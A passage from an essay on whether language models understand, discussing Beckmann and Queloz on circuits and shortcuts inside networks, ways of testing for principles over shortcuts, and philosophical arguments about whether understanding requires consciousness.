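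Beckmann and Queloz say that the finished circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding in the philosophical literature, because it rests on a true principle, connects many facts and works for new cases. This seems too generous. The network has no way to explain anything, and it passes only a very narrow test of use, since it couldn't use its rule to work out what day of the week it will be in 100 days. The circuit is better evidence for a more modest claim, that training a network to predict answers can replace a table with a rule.

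### Rules and shortcuts together

The small network ended up relying on its rule, but large language models usually keep their shortcuts alongside their rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, as in the two calculations that Claude used to add 36 and 59. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, words like "plays" make it more likely to name any sport, while his name separately makes it more likely to say basketball. Even the Othello model has features that track how late it is in the game and make it favour squares near the edge, whatever the position.

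Sometimes a shortcut overrides a sound method. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of a logical argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd. One such argument concludes that some apples are institutions because "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions". The argument is valid, assuming there are any apples, but a model that also responds to how plausible the sentences sound may reject it.

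People take shortcuts like this too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. In their view, language models lack this drive towards simple principles and have little central control over which mechanism determines the output. They conclude that even success across many tasks can't show whether a model is relying on a principle or on many shortcuts, so people shouldn't trust the model as they would a person with the same record.

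This is partly right, but having shortcuts doesn't mean that a system lacks understanding. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may also be able to work it out, and memorizing the answer doesn't count against her understanding. Her understanding depends on how she responds when memory and method disagree. If she misremembers the answer as 54, she should correct herself after counting seven rows of eight chairs.

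Testers can also learn more from behaviour than Beckmann and Queloz suggest, if they choose cases in which the shortcut and the principle give different answers. The argument about apples is one such case, because its premises sound wrong but its conclusion still follows. A model that judged hundreds of such arguments correctly would probably be following their logical form. But testers have to guess the shortcut first, and looking inside the model can help them do that.

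In some models, researchers can partly separate recall from reasoning. Merullo and colleagues identified the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. Removing those parts made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly preserved its logical reasoning.

### Whether understanding has to be conscious

No circuit found inside an AI system would have convinced Searle that the system understands. He thought brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a computer doesn't gain these powers by running a program. He later argued that a state can be truly mental only if it could become conscious.

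In *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) reports that David Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of understanding: the ability to explain something, the ability to use it, and the subjective experience of understanding it. The two tests measure the first two kinds, but they don't show whether a system with both abilities experiences anything.

David Bourget points out in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017) that people can believe something without grasping it. For example, someone who has never seen any colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but she doesn't fully grasp what she believes. One theory is that she lacks the right inferences, but Bourget prefers the theory that she lacks the right conscious experience.

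A woman who has never seen red could use a device that measures colour to sort tomatoes as well as anyone, and she could learn everything that scientists know about red light. But it is hard to deny that she would still be missing something, because she wouldn't know what red looks like.

Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but understands this much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. But the comparison might help because it lets her work out other facts, such as that about 109 Earths would fit side by side across the Sun. A program could calculate this from the original figure without picturing anything, since 109³ is about 1.3 million. So the example doesn't clearly show that the experience itself is part of understanding.

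The usual objection to requiring conscious experience for understanding is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. People who feel that they understand zips often can't explain them, and a false theory can produce the same feeling as a true one. This is a good reason not to treat the feeling as proof of understanding, but it doesn't refute Bourget, who is talking about consciously grasping what a claim says, not the sense of having got it right. And even if conscious experience isn't enough for understanding, it might still be necessary.

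The claim that understanding always requires consciousness is harder to defend. A person can go to bed with a problem unsolved and wake up knowing the answer, so at least some of the work of understanding can happen without her awareness. One could reply that she understands the answer only once she is awake and thinking about it. But then it is hard to explain why we say that a sleeping engineer understands bridges, unless we mean only that she could bring the relevant facts to mind.

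Consciousness may matter more for some subjects than others. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't yet had the experiences that would teach her. Chen and colleagues suggest that such experiences might be needed to build the right internal model, but that the understanding itself would consist in having the model. If so, something that acquired the same model in another way could understand love without having felt it. It isn't obvious that this is possible, but it is much easier to believe that something could understand why ice floats without being conscious.

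Asking AI systems whether they are conscious is unlikely to settle the question. Defays reports that in February 2026, when someone asked ChatGPT whether it understood the text it generated, it replied, "No. I predict patterns based on training data." He gives this answer little weight because developers train such systems not to claim consciousness. A yes from a model trained to say yes would be no better evidence. There is also no widely accepted way to measure experience, so if all understanding requires experience, nobody can currently tell whether any AI system understands anything.

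People on either side of this disagreement can agree about what a system will get right when the questions are about falling objects or broken software. The disagreement matters more when someone wants to be understood. Chen and colleagues note that people value empathetic words less once they realise a machine produced them. A widow may reasonably prefer to talk to someone who has felt grief, even if a program would say the same things.
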